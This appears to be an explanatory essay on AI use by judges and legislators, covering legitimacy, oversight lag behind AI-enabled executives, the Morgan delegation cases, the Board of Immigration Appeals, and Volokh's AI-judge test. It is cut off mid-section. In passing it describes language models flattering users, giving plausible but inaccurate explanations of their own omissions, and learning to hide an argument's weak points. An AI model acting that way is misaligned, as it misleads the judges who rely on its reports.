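# AI-Assisted Judging and Legislating, and the Legitimacy of Human Checks

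## What makes a check legitimate, and why AI presses courts and legislatures to work faster

A check is one institution's power to review, block or undo what another does. Courts and legislatures check the executive. A court can strike down an agency's decision, and a legislature can withhold money, summon officials to explain themselves or change the law an agency works under. In AI-assisted judging and legislating, judges, legislators and their staffs use artificial intelligence in this work, for instance to search a case file, summarise a bill or draft a ruling. The practice is a few years old and uneven. Several legal scholars in the United States argue that it has to spread, because the executive is also adopting AI and may otherwise act faster than anyone can review.

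People have reason to respect a ruling or a statute partly because of who made it and how. When software has done most of the reading and writing, a judge's signature and a legislator's vote look the same as before. Whether they carry the same authority depends on how much of the deciding the person did, and nobody can tell that from the document.

### The basic terms

Suppose a transport agency grounds a small airline's planes over a maintenance fault. The airline says the planes are sound and asks a court to lift the order.

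Legitimacy has two senses. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy when others have reason to respect its right to decide. The judge in the airline's case has it if the law assigns her the case, she has no stake in the outcome and she hears both sides, even if every passenger in the country hates the ruling. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept a decision or institution as rightful, which researchers measure in surveys and experiments. If seven in ten passengers tell a pollster that the court was entitled to rule as it did, perceived legitimacy is high, even if the judge secretly took a bribe. Surveys can therefore measure whether people accept AI in the courtroom, but not whether they should.

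Independent judgment means forming one's own view of the facts, law and values at stake, without deferring to the body under review or to an adviser. The judge exercises it when she looks at the maintenance records and decides for herself whether the fault justified the grounding. Human judges have always fallen short of this at times. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical emissions case (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

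Delegation is handing all or part of a decision to someone or something other than the person the law names. The judge delegates the whole decision if she tells her clerk to settle the matter and signs what he gives her. She delegates part of it, less visibly, if the clerk picks which of the airline's forty exhibits she reads, since the ones he leaves out cannot affect her ruling.

The duty to give reasons is the legal obligation to state the grounds of a decision so that parties, appeal courts and the public can test them. Suppose the judge explains that she lifted the grounding because the agency relied on an inspection of a different aircraft. The agency then knows what it must fix in its case, an appeal court can check the inspection report to see whether she was right, and the next airline knows what it can argue. Courts have developed case law on how much explanation is enough. Writing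 out a reason can also show the writer that it does not hold. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, warns that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

Decision support is a system that informs or drafts a decision that a human formally makes, such as a program that summarises a plane's maintenance records and proposes a ruling for the judge to sign. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a judge late in the day might read in the summary that a fault is minor and not open the records. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's output or can override it. If an agency's software selects planes to ground and an inspector must approve each order before it goes out, the inspector is in the loop even if he doesn't look at the plane.

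Most of these uses now rely on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train a model on an enormous body of human writing. The model then drafts text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance from the continuations that its training makes likely. The result is fluent, but *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) explains that how true a passage sounds is only a loose guide to its accuracy, though looking up documents or reasoning in steps can make the model more accurate.

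### Why judges and legislators need different things from their own work

A US federal judge never faces the voters. The president nominates her, the Senate confirms her, and she keeps the post for life unless Congress removes her. Alexander Hamilton, defending this design in *Federalist* No. 78, wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Her claim on the losing side's obedience therefore comes from the way she reached the decision. She gave both sides an impartial hearing, and she set out reasons that they can attack on appeal. (Many US states do elect their judges, but no one there thinks that winning an election excuses a judge from hearing the defendant.)

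The executive gets some of its legitimacy from this procedure. The legal scholar Louis Jaffe, whom Caputo quotes, called the availability of judicial review "the necessary condition, psychologically if not logically" of administrative power that claims to be legitimate. The phrase covers both senses of legitimacy, perhaps on purpose. Citizens accept an agency's power more readily when they can challenge it in court, and according to most theories they are right to. Review that is only a formality would therefore damage the executive's legitimacy as well as the court's.

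Legislators get their legitimacy from election and open voting. A member of parliament need not be impartial, since her voters sent her there to take a side, and generally no law requires her to explain a vote. She may have cast it out of conviction or party loyalty, or in exchange for a bridge in her district. The public can see how she voted and decline to re-elect her. No one expects her to have written the bill, either. *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, a January 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites research on US state legislatures which found that the worst-resourced ones copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills.

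Judges and legislators therefore stand to lose different things when AI writes their drafts. For a judge, drafting the reasons is close to the core of what gives the ruling its authority. A legislator's core act is the vote, and she already votes on bills that other people wrote. When AI writes the bill, she mainly stands to lose an understanding of what she is voting for and a real argument with colleagues about it.

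Election also matters because the executive can claim legitimacy from it too. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, points to Supreme Court opinions stressing that only the president and vice president answer to a national electorate. A legislature can point to its own elections in response, but federal judges are not elected. If a federal court's hearings and reasons become a formality, it has little other claim to legitimacy when it opposes an elected president.

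### The oversight-lag argument

Oversight lag is the gap that opens when an executive uses AI to act faster than its overseers can review. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, states the worry most fully in that October 2025 lecture and in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda he published with two colleagues the following May. Together, the two texts contain an argument with three premises about the executive, one about remedies, and a conclusion about what courts and legislatures should do.

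In January 2026 ProPublica reported on a plan at the US Department of Transportation to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Complex rules take months and sometimes years to write. The department's general counsel told staff that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We're flooding the zone," he said, according to meeting notes. These were goals, not results, and some of his staff thought the plan reckless. One who watched a demonstration recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the regulatory text itself. A draft binds nobody, and US law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect. But faster drafting gives overseers more rules to read in the same number of weeks.

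Rozenshtein's hypothetical example unfolds much faster. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the US east coast. An American military system detects the intrusion within 30 milliseconds and, in under a second, selects a counterattack that planners authorised in advance. Three minutes later, it has disrupted the other country's air defences and communications. An officer learns of the completed operation at 3:51, the president hears about it over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress find out from CNN later that day. Rozenshtein says the developments he describes require only the tools available in 2025 or the few years after.

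The next premise is that AI could help a president coordinate the executive branch. A president commands nearly three million civilian employees, and many of them delay, misread instructions, or don't know what he wants. In a conversation with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein imagined an "oracle", a system trained on the president's speeches and past decisions, which officials would have to consult before carrying out any policy. O'Keefe and colleagues add that human subordinates sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they fear prosecution or have a conscience, and that by default software has neither motive. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of such refusal, the South Korean commanders who declined to follow orders in the constitutional crisis of 2024.

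Outside overseers depend on this friction, perhaps more than they notice. A slow bureaucracy gives courts time to act, and disloyal officials leak. The Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, two of the agenda's examples, became public because insiders talked. Without insiders, a court or congressional committee has more to catch and less warning.

Opacity is another problem. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that even its designers cannot fully explain and that national security secrecy keeps judges and legislators from examining. The agenda adds that software acting online need not reveal that it belongs to the government, so an injured person may not know whom to sue.

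A court's main tool for stopping the government in time is the injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, especially the preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before the case is over. If the government completes an operation before anyone reaches a court, there is nothing left to enjoin. Citizens must then seek redress after the fact, which O'Keefe and colleagues call harder to secure against the federal government and sometimes inadequate. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends this concern to AI agents that enforce every rule at superhuman speed, since people who want to challenge a law might face its penalties before a court could hear them.

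Courts have trouble keeping up even when the other side isn't using AI. In 2017, according to an opinion piece in HeraldNet, they blocked the first two versions of President Trump's ban on travel from several majority-Muslim countries but eventually let a third take effect. Delay can also decide a case by itself. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) follows the copyright suit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the docket had passed 1,300 entries with no resolution near, and the industry had grown so large that a judge would find it very hard to rule against its basic methods. The paper is about private companies, but a government program that had run for three years on a contested AI system would probably put a judge in the same position.

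Legislatures are slow because they need a majority to act, and Congress usually also needs the signature of the president whose power it wants to limit. No tool can remove these requirements. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) found the same imbalance between the branches in North Carolina, where the executive could set up AI inventories and oversight teams alone, but rights that citizens could enforce had to wait for the General Assembly.

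On this argument, the overseers need AI too. O'Keefe and colleagues write of "differential acceleration", which means building up AI capabilities in the other branches, especially the judiciary, faster than they would otherwise grow. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes training and custom tools for judges and lawmakers, fellowships for technical experts, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on new technology. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to let legislators write more detailed statutes on more subjects, leaving agencies less discretion. Caputo proposes that courts and Congress use AI to query agency records too large for them to read.

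### Where the argument is weaker

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that the US government was competent to build anything like the oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded this for the all-embracing version, but argued that a model that scores every asylum application would be easy to build, and that even a modest gain matters when the presidency is already so strong. The May agenda likewise grants that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. These counts show that agencies are adopting AI, but they don't measure how much faster anyone works.

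Goldsmith also asked why tighter presidential control should be a bad thing, given that voters choose the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein responded by imagining the same power in the hands of the other party, and he admitted that past this point the dispute is about democratic theory. The case for stronger overseers depends little on who is right, because Goldsmith's question assumed that law constrains the AI. Someone has to be able to tell when it does not and stop the AI, and that job falls to courts and legislatures, which are falling behind.

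A more damaging objection is that AI may be the wrong way to reduce much of the delay. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted the AI company Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend treats this as an example of fast relief, and he argues that judges in slow cases could also move faster if they valued an early answer more and a complete record less. At the other extreme, a cyber operation that lasts three minutes is over before a case reaches any judge, so better software would not help her stop it.

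For that second kind of problem, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress forbid certain uses of AI by default, possibly including criminal investigation and domestic intelligence. The president would have to submit each system for approval by statute, somewhat as he submits a cabinet nominee to the Senate. Legislators would check the system before it runs, so they could work at human speed rather than match the executive's pace. O'Keefe accepts that this asks a lot of a gridlocked Congress.

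AI can still help courts and legislatures with the large middle ground of rules, case files and agency records, where reading is the bottleneck. The oversight-lag argument looks sound here to the extent that agencies begin to produce text as fast as the Transportation Department hoped. Ordinary litigants add to the pressure. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal civil suits without a lawyer, warns of a mismatch if AI helps them draft filings faster than courts can process them, since procurement rules, ethics standards and worries about reliability may slow the courts' own adoption. The study adds that courts may not want AI in the first place.

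### The dilemma

Overseers may need AI to work fast enough to check anything, but if they rely on it, they may check in name only. Rozenshtein warns that this could happen in the executive branch, where a legal requirement to keep a human in the loop could decay into rubber-stamping. He does not apply the warning to the judges and legislators whose technical capacity he wants to build, but it fits them just as well. A judge who has to approve ninety machine-drafted rulings by Friday could satisfy such a requirement without carefully reviewing any of them.

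Ascher, who writes about agencies, proposes that officials should not use a model's output where verifying it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves, and should not let the model produce more text than people can properly review. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a regulation fits the holding of one case, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the regulation is consistent with every relevant precedent.

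In the grounded airline's case, the record might run to ten thousand pages. If the court's software points the judge to three pages that contradict the agency, she can read them herself and save weeks without giving up any judgment. If it reports that nothing in the record helps the airline, the only full check is to read the whole record. An overseer who is short of time wants the second kind of answer at least as much as the first, because most of the reading in any large file goes into establishing that nothing else is there. Ascher suggests partial checks, such as testing the tool on old records that people have already analysed, or asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. These show how reliable the tool usually is, but the judge would still have to trust it in the case before her.

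Judges take a good clerk's word too, and Ascher stresses that managing fallible subordinates is an old problem. But the comparison is limited because, in Ascher's account, language models lack a clerk's understanding of context, have no professional reputation to lose, and tend to tell users what they want to hear. A judge who already leans towards the agency and shows it in her question may get back a better-written version of her own hunch.

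O'Keefe thinks it unwise for Congress to rely on executive-branch bodies to assess AI systems, and he wants an expert office that Congress alone controls. The same caution seems right for the AI tools that courts and legislatures use. If an agency drafted a rule with Gemini and a court used Gemini to review it, the court might well miss whatever the agency had missed, and it would be less independent of the agency than it appeared.

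The agenda of May 2026 asks which AI tools could help the judiciary close the gap with an AI-enabled executive "without compromising other judicial values", but it does not list those values. Based on what gives a judge her authority, the ones at risk seem to be the hearing, in which she must be open to persuasion by what the parties put before her, and the reasons for her decision, which must be the ones that moved her. AI poses less of a problem for legislators when they make law, because the public can still punish them for how they vote on a machine-written bill. This safeguard does not extend to their oversight of the executive. A committee member who questions an official from a summary she has not checked can miss the one document that mattered, and her voters will probably never find out that it existed.

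## Judges who decide on other people's work: the Morgan cases and fast-tracked immigration appeals

Judges relied on other people's reading and drafting long before software could do either, so courts have already had to settle how much of a decision someone can delegate and still be the person who made it. The best-known American answer comes from a long dispute over fees for selling livestock in Kansas City.

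### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1930 the US Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the rates charged by market agencies, firms that bought and sold livestock on commission at the Kansas City stockyards. A statute let him set maximum rates, but only after a "full hearing". A departmental examiner took about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and an Acting Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments. In June 1933 the Secretary signed an order reducing the rates. The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

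The government answered that it would be a "novel and dangerous doctrine" to let losing parties make officials testify about how carefully they had deliberated. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Supreme Court, sided with the market agencies. He wrote that the duty to weigh the evidence was like a judge's and was "not an impersonal obligation": "The one who decides must hear." The Court sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their allegations.

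That sentence sounds stricter than the ruling was. Hughes allowed assistants to make inquiries, an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified the order. Hughes did not object to delegation itself. If the Acting Secretary had made the findings and the order after hearing the argument, the only question would have been whether the statute let the Secretary delegate the decision to him. The alleged fault was that the Acting Secretary heard the argument but left the decision to the Secretary, who had not heard it. A judge who signs a model's draft without looking at the case would be in the Secretary's position.

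The Secretary then gave testimony that the justices called "full and candid". He had read parts of the record to get a general sense of it, read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and held several conferences with officials. The Bureau of Animal Industry, which had handled the government's side of the case, wrote 180 findings for him, and he adopted them with a few changes to the rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau", and many judges could probably describe their use of a clerk's memo in much the same way.

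In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court threw out the order mainly because of how its findings were prepared. The people prosecuting the case had written the findings and discussed them with the Secretary in private, and the market agencies saw them only when the order arrived. Hughes compared this to a trial judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings and never shows them to the defendant. The justices assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. But when they refused a rehearing a month later, they added that he had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier assumption, and it left unclear how much of the evidence he had to read.

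"Hear" now means something fairly modest. According to LSU Law Center's *Agency Head*, a summary of the doctrine, an agency head need not read the whole record or write the decision, but may not simply rubber-stamp what the staff decided.

### Why the duty is hard to enforce

The Secretary later set rates again, for 1933 to 1937, to settle who should get more than half a million dollars in disputed commissions. The agencies went back to court. The trial judges let the agencies' lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. The lawyers stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum favourable to the agencies.

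In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that an official who decides cases as a judge does deserves the same protection. He also defended the Secretary's handling of the enormous record, saying that judges do much the same in similar situations.

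There are good reasons to protect judges from questions about how they reached a decision. Losing parties would like to cross-examine the judge, and a judge who expected it might stop trying out doubtful ideas on her clerks. But the 1936 and 1941 rulings are hard to reconcile, because the first requires the person who decides to consider the evidence and the second usually bars the losing party from asking whether she did. Later courts have allowed questions after a strong showing of bad faith, but that is difficult to show without asking the questions first.

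That leaves the parties with only the written ruling. They can point out that it ignores the main argument or cites a case that does not exist. Mistakes of this kind exposed AI use by chambers staff in two federal courts in 2025. If a ruling has no such mistakes, the parties cannot tell from it whether AI was used. A detailed, well-organised opinion used to be at least some evidence that a person had spent time on the case, but language models have made it much weaker evidence.

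### The help that courts already accept

Law clerks are judges' most familiar helpers. In the federal courts they are mostly recent law graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, and in many chambers they write the first draft of an opinion. The parties never see the clerk's memo or learn how much of the draft the judge kept.

Magistrate judges, whom district judges appoint for fixed terms to handle parts of a case, do more and do it openly. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a defendant and federal agents gave conflicting accounts of how he had come to make incriminating statements. A magistrate heard them, believed the agents and recommended admitting the statements. The district judge agreed without hearing the witnesses, and the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. By statute, the judge must decide afresh any part of the magistrate's report that a party objects to,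 but he need not hold the hearing again. The majority also remarked that rejecting a magistrate's view of a crucial witness without hearing that witness could raise serious questions. It is therefore legally safer for the judge to agree with the magistrate than to disagree, which is an uncomfortable incentive in a system meant to produce independent judgment.

Judges may even adopt findings drafted by one side's lawyer. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge decided that a city had refused a woman a job because of her sex, told the lawyers so, and asked her lawyer to draft the findings. The city objected to the draft, and the judge's final version departed from it. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a winning party's findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the court's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.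 The case differs from the 1938 Morgan case because the city saw the draft in time to answer it.

British law goes further for ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had requisitioned a food factory in wartime under a power that belonged to the minister. The Court of Appeal treated the official's decision as the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could attend personally to everything done in his name, and that the minister answered to Parliament for his officials' work. Legislators who vote on text written by a drafting office are in a similar position, since they answer to voters for the result. But no parliament can question a judge about a ruling, so *Carltona* offers little support for a judge who lets someone else decide.

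Courts thus seem to accept a helper's work on a judge's decision if the parties could see and challenge it, as with a magistrate's report, or if the helper has no side in the case and works under the judge's control, as a clerk does. The Bureau's findings in 1938 met neither condition.

### Speed without AI: the immigration appeals of 2002

These cases offer little evidence about what happens when the person deciding has almost no time. In 2002 the Justice Department provided something close to a test. Its Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the executive branch and not the independent judiciary, reviews the rulings of immigration judges, mostly for people facing deportation. Members usually sat in panels of three. Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted the backlog of 56,000 cases cleared by March 2003.

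Under rules that took effect in September 2002, a single Board member decided most appeals. That member could affirm with an order that gave no reasons and used wording fixed by regulation. The Board also had to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. A Department of Justice fact sheet (2002) set a target of 90 days for a single-member decision once a case was ready. Ashcroft planned to shrink the Board from 23 seats to 11, and he named productivity as one factor in who would stay.

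Staff attorneys assessed the evidence in each case and proposed a decision, which the member approved or changed. If software replaced the attorneys, this would be decision support with a human in the loop.

*Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, a January 2003 Los Angeles Times investigation, found that Board members had changed how they decided cases well before the rules took effect. Summary rulings rose from 9 percent of decisions in February 2002 to 38 percent in March and more than half by August. Monthly output grew from 1,800 cases in 2000 to more than 5,200. On 31 October 2002, two members each signed more than 50 decisions, about one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day without a break. The Department objected that the date on a decision showed when the Board had mailed it, but Board members privately did not dispute that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

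The Board turned down 86 percent of appeals that October, against 59 percent a year earlier. The increase does not prove that the Board made more mistakes, because the new standard for reviewing facts was bound to make appeals harder to win, and hurried members may have taken the weakest cases first. Individual cases are better evidence. Prakong Thanthima, a Thai seamstress, was one of 72 people found in a California sweatshop in 1995 whom the immigration service described as slaves. The immigration court sent her hearing notice to the sweatshop, which had closed, although the service had her correct address on file. A judge ordered her deported for failing to appear, and the Board rejected her appeal in two paragraphs. Another man lost without any explanation, and his lawyer complained that there was "no way of knowing whether he [the Board member] read the file", which has usually been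 true since the 1941 Morgan ruling.

The government considered the reform a success. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006) reported that the backlog had fallen to about 28,000 by January 2006. Federal courts still upheld more than 90 percent of the Board's decisions, with no significant change in the rate, and every federal circuit had found the new rules lawful. But the share of the Board's decisions that people took to the federal courts had risen from 5 percent to about 30 percent, and the number of petitions from roughly 125 a month to more than 1,000. If the courts overturned 8 percent throughout, for example, the number of decisions they sent back rose from ten a month to eighty. The agency thought that some people might be petitioning only to postpone deportation. If so, the new petitions should have been weaker than the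 old ones, and the courts should have upheld a larger share of the decisions. One would expect a flat rate if the decisions had got somewhat worse, though other explanations are possible.

The best-known criticism came from Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, in *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (Posner, 2005). He reported that his court had reversed the Board, in whole or in part, in 40 percent of the 136 petitions it resolved on the merits in a year, compared with 18 percent of 82 civil cases where the government was defending a judgment in its favour. The 40 percent figure covers one circuit and excludes petitions resolved on other grounds, which may explain much of the gap from the government's national figure. Jellal Benslimane, a Moroccan married to an American, faced removal because he had not given the immigration judge a copy of a form that the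 immigration authorities already held. The Board had a copy by the time it ruled against him. Posner concluded that the handling of such cases had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice".

Posner did not blame the streamlining for this. He wrote that the court did not know whether a lack of resources was the cause and that the problem was "not of recent origin". Much of his evidence concerned the immigration judges rather than the Board. Two years later his court, the Seventh Circuit, was readier to point to workload, and in *Kadia v. Mukasey* (2007) it described the Immigration Court as "grossly understaffed" and the Board as "sorely overworked". In another 2007 case, summarised in the National Immigrant Justice Center's *Mekhael v. Mukasey*, Posner wrote that the Department could not "defeat judicial review by refusing to staff" the two bodies adequately. The Department of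 Justice (2008) said that concern about the quality of decisions, including the Board's, had led it to review the whole system.

The episode doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of speed. Members had less time per case, but they also had a new legal standard, no colleagues to catch their errors, and reason to fear for their jobs. Still, the courts upheld the arrangement. A rule that a person must make the final decision would have changed nothing at the Board, because a person already signed every order.

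The pressure on the Board has since grown, with 202,946 appeals pending at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, up from 37,285 a decade earlier. In February 2026 the Department issued a rule making dismissal the default unless a majority of members voted to hear the case. It argued that the Board "cannot — and does not need to — adjudicate every case on the merits", as quoted in The Independent's *DOJ wants to turbocharge deportations by swiftly dismissing immigration court appeals*. A federal judge struck down the core of the rule in March because the Department had not taken public comments first, according to The News International's *US judge blocks Trump bid to fast-track immigration appeal dismissals*. *Immigration Board Finalizes Plan To Quickly Dismiss Appeals* (Briseño, 2026) reported that officials approved a final rule in November directing the Board to dismiss quickly any case without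 "novel" issues.

This complicates the case against machine help, because the alternative is not always careful human review. If the Board would otherwise dismiss someone's appeal without considering its merits, a competent machine summary that a busy member skims might be an improvement for that person.

### Is AI just another clerk?

Suppose the judge in the grounded airline's case has a model draft her ruling, checks the passages that matter against the record, and signs it. Nobody would have complained if a clerk had written the same draft, even though the Senate did not confirm the clerk, who may be a year out of law school. If a ruling drafted by a clerk is still the judge's own, it is hard to see why one drafted by a model would not be.

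The comparison with a clerk holds up reasonably well for a single draft that the judge really checks. It is weaker for how the helper is selected. A judge interviews her clerks, reads their writing and chooses them, whereas a company trains the model, a court administrator may buy it, and the company may replace it with a new version halfway through a case. But a court can test a model on a thousand old cases before adopting it, which nobody can do with a graduate.

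A clerk also owes the judge confidentiality and stays out of cases in which he has a stake. With a model, the concern is its maker's stake. When Anthropic sued the Defense Department in 2026, a clerk with a job offer from Anthropic would normally have had to stay off the case. A judge who used the company's model to draft a ruling in such a suit would be getting help from a party's product. The same concern arises, less visibly, whenever the government is a party and also a large customer of the model's supplier.

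Clerks and AI models both take instructions. After a few months, a good clerk knows, for example, that his judge wants to see the losing side's best argument, and he includes it without being asked. A model works from its training, what the judge types, and sometimes standing instructions from the developer that the judge never sees.

Clerks and models are harder to compare when it comes to questioning them. A judge can ask her clerk whether he opened exhibit 31, and he can remember whether he did. He may also tell her the next morning that they both got it wrong. If she asks a model why it left out exhibit 31, it will write a plausible explanation, which may not describe what caused the omission. But it can find every mention of the exhibit in seconds. She will do better asking it where something is in the record, which she can check, than why it reached a conclusion.

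The analogy between a clerk and an AI model fails most clearly on scale. A careless clerk spoils the work of one chambers for a year, but if hundreds of judges use the same model, they may all get the same point wrong. A clerk's slowness also limits how many drafts a judge can sign in a week. At the Board, human staff attorneys could already produce so many proposed decisions that some members had only about ten minutes for each. Faster drafting would give members more decisions to review without giving them more time, and automation bias is likely to be worst when they have the most to review.

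Clerks answer to the judge, and district judges can remove a magistrate judge for good cause. A judge who finds that a model has misled her can stop using it, but she has no authority over the company that made it, so she carries the responsibility alone. This isn't unfair, since the ruling was always hers, but it means she needs to check a model's work more closely than a trusted clerk's.

The magistrate judge may be a better precedent for AI than the clerk. A court could show both sides the machine's summary or proposed findings before ruling, let them object, and require the judge to decide every disputed point afresh. The airline's lawyers know the record better than the judge does and have every reason to find the exhibit that the software missed. This procedure would avoid the main fault in the 1938 Morgan case, where the agencies saw the findings too late to answer them. It would do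 less for the many immigrants who appeal without a lawyer. It would also still depend on the judge reading the objections with an open mind, and under the 1941 ruling the losing side could almost never question her about whether she had.

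## Volokh's proposal for an AI judge, and the dispute over whether a human must decide

Clerks and magistrate judges work for a judge who still makes the decision. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argued that a human may not have to make the decision. He thought a court should in principle let a program decide cases by itself if the program's opinions persuaded experts at least as often as human judges' opinions did. He offered the idea as a thought experiment, almost four years before the release of ChatGPT, and admitted that such a program might never exist.

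Volokh's argument also applies to AI that only assists judges. A program fit to replace a judge is surely fit to advise one, so anyone who accepts the argument has little reason to object when a judge reads an AI's draft and signs it. Someone who welcomes such drafts but opposes AI judges has to explain what the human judge adds.

### The blind comparison

Volokh calls his procedure the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges decide the same ten cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human in the contest. It does not have to match the best, because the courts cannot staff every bench with their best judge. For a seat on the Supreme Court,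 Volokh would compare the program with the usual candidates, who are mostly respected appeal judges.

The panel has no answer key for disputed points of law, because experts disagree about the right answer and one expert may find several answers defensible. Volokh therefore asks each evaluator only whether the opinion persuaded her to agree with the result, rather than just to admire the craftsmanship. He points out that an evaluator who keeps agreeing with a judge's rulings can hardly call it a bad judge. Questions of fact, such as whether a mechanic signed the grounded plane's log, need a different test because they have a right answer. For these, Volokh would use cases in which the organisers know the truth, for example because decisive evidence turned up later, and would keep that evidence from the contestants.

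To become a judge, a program that can persuade needs only the ability to compare how persuasive opinions are. In the airline's case, it would write the best opinion it could for lifting the grounding and the best for upholding it, then issue the one it estimated was more likely to persuade.

Volokh would have software take on less controversial jobs before it judged cases. It would first interpret for witnesses and write briefs for lawyers. Next it would draft opinions after a judge had told it the result, and later it would propose the result as well. Once judges almost never had to revise its proposals, and it had passed the blind test, they could promote it and stop checking each opinion, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs when it makes her a partner. Businesses could try AI arbitrators before anyone imposed AI judges on defendants. Volokh concedes that AI judges would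 generally require changes to the federal and state constitutions, that hackers or litigants might exploit flaws in the software, and that public hostility could be reason enough to reject AI judges. He would also allow an all-human council to review the most contested cases, on subjects such as abortion or gun rights.

Some critics had already argued that a machine cannot judge at all, however good its opinions look. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagined the discovery that the head of the US Supreme Court was a machine. In the passages that Volokh quotes, they argue that following a rule takes more than producing the right output. It also takes a history among people who live by the rule and a sense that one ought to obey it. Volokh answers with two imaginary judges. Hal works from the rules of law as its programmers wrote them down, while Robby generates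 millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. Likewise, if the evaluators want compassionate judgments, they can look for them in the opinions, and it doesn't matter to him whether the author felt anything.

Volokh's proposal is harder to defend on the duty to give reasons. He accepts that the program's opinion need not describe how the program reached its result. The opinion would give the most persuasive justification available, and he thinks human judges often do the same, because they can't observe their own reasoning either. He is probably right about many rulings. But a judge can reread her persuasive draft, go back to the record and decide that she was wrong. Volokh's program chooses the result whose opinion scores best, so it has no separate assessment of the case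 to test the opinion against.

### Would a good judge make a good adviser?

An AI that passed the test would be useful to a judge. It would also be very good at getting her to agree with it, which is not always good in an adviser. The judge in the airline's case wants to know where the draft is weakest, but a developer who trained a program to win Volokh's contest would have rewarded it for opinions whose weak points readers did not notice or did not mind.

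Volokh relies on the panel to prevent this. Retired judges have spent decades listening to people paid to persuade them, and he trusts them to see through rhetorical tricks. That trust seems reasonable for the arguments an opinion contains, but less so for what it leaves out. If the evaluators do not know the full record, an opinion that omits the one exhibit favouring the airline will look as sound to them as an honest one. His separate test for fact-finding would catch some of these omissions if the organisers used files as long and messy as real ones.

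The other evidence Volokh would use, that judges almost never revise the program's proposals, is weaker. Judges seldom change a draft they trust because it is good, but they also seldom change one they have no time to read. The members of the Board of Immigration Appeals who signed 50 decisions in a day can't have rewritten many of them. A court that counted unrevised drafts as proof of quality might promote the software because of its judges' automation bias.

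Volokh mentions in passing a safer arrangement, in which the program would write an opinion for each plausible outcome and the judge would adopt the one that convinced her. To choose, she would have to find where the opinions disagree and look at the evidence on those points. This would take longer than approving one draft, but much less time than writing her own opinion.

### The same appeal before GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

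Volokh says that whether to use AI judges turns chiefly on how good their opinions are, and researchers have begun to collect evidence. Eric Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. (This Posner is a law professor, and the son of the judge who criticised the immigration Board.)

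The case came in four versions, which varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. This two-by-two design lets researchers measure the effect of each factor while holding the other constant. If only precedent matters to whoever decides the appeal, the outcome should change with the precedent but not with the portrayal of the defendant.

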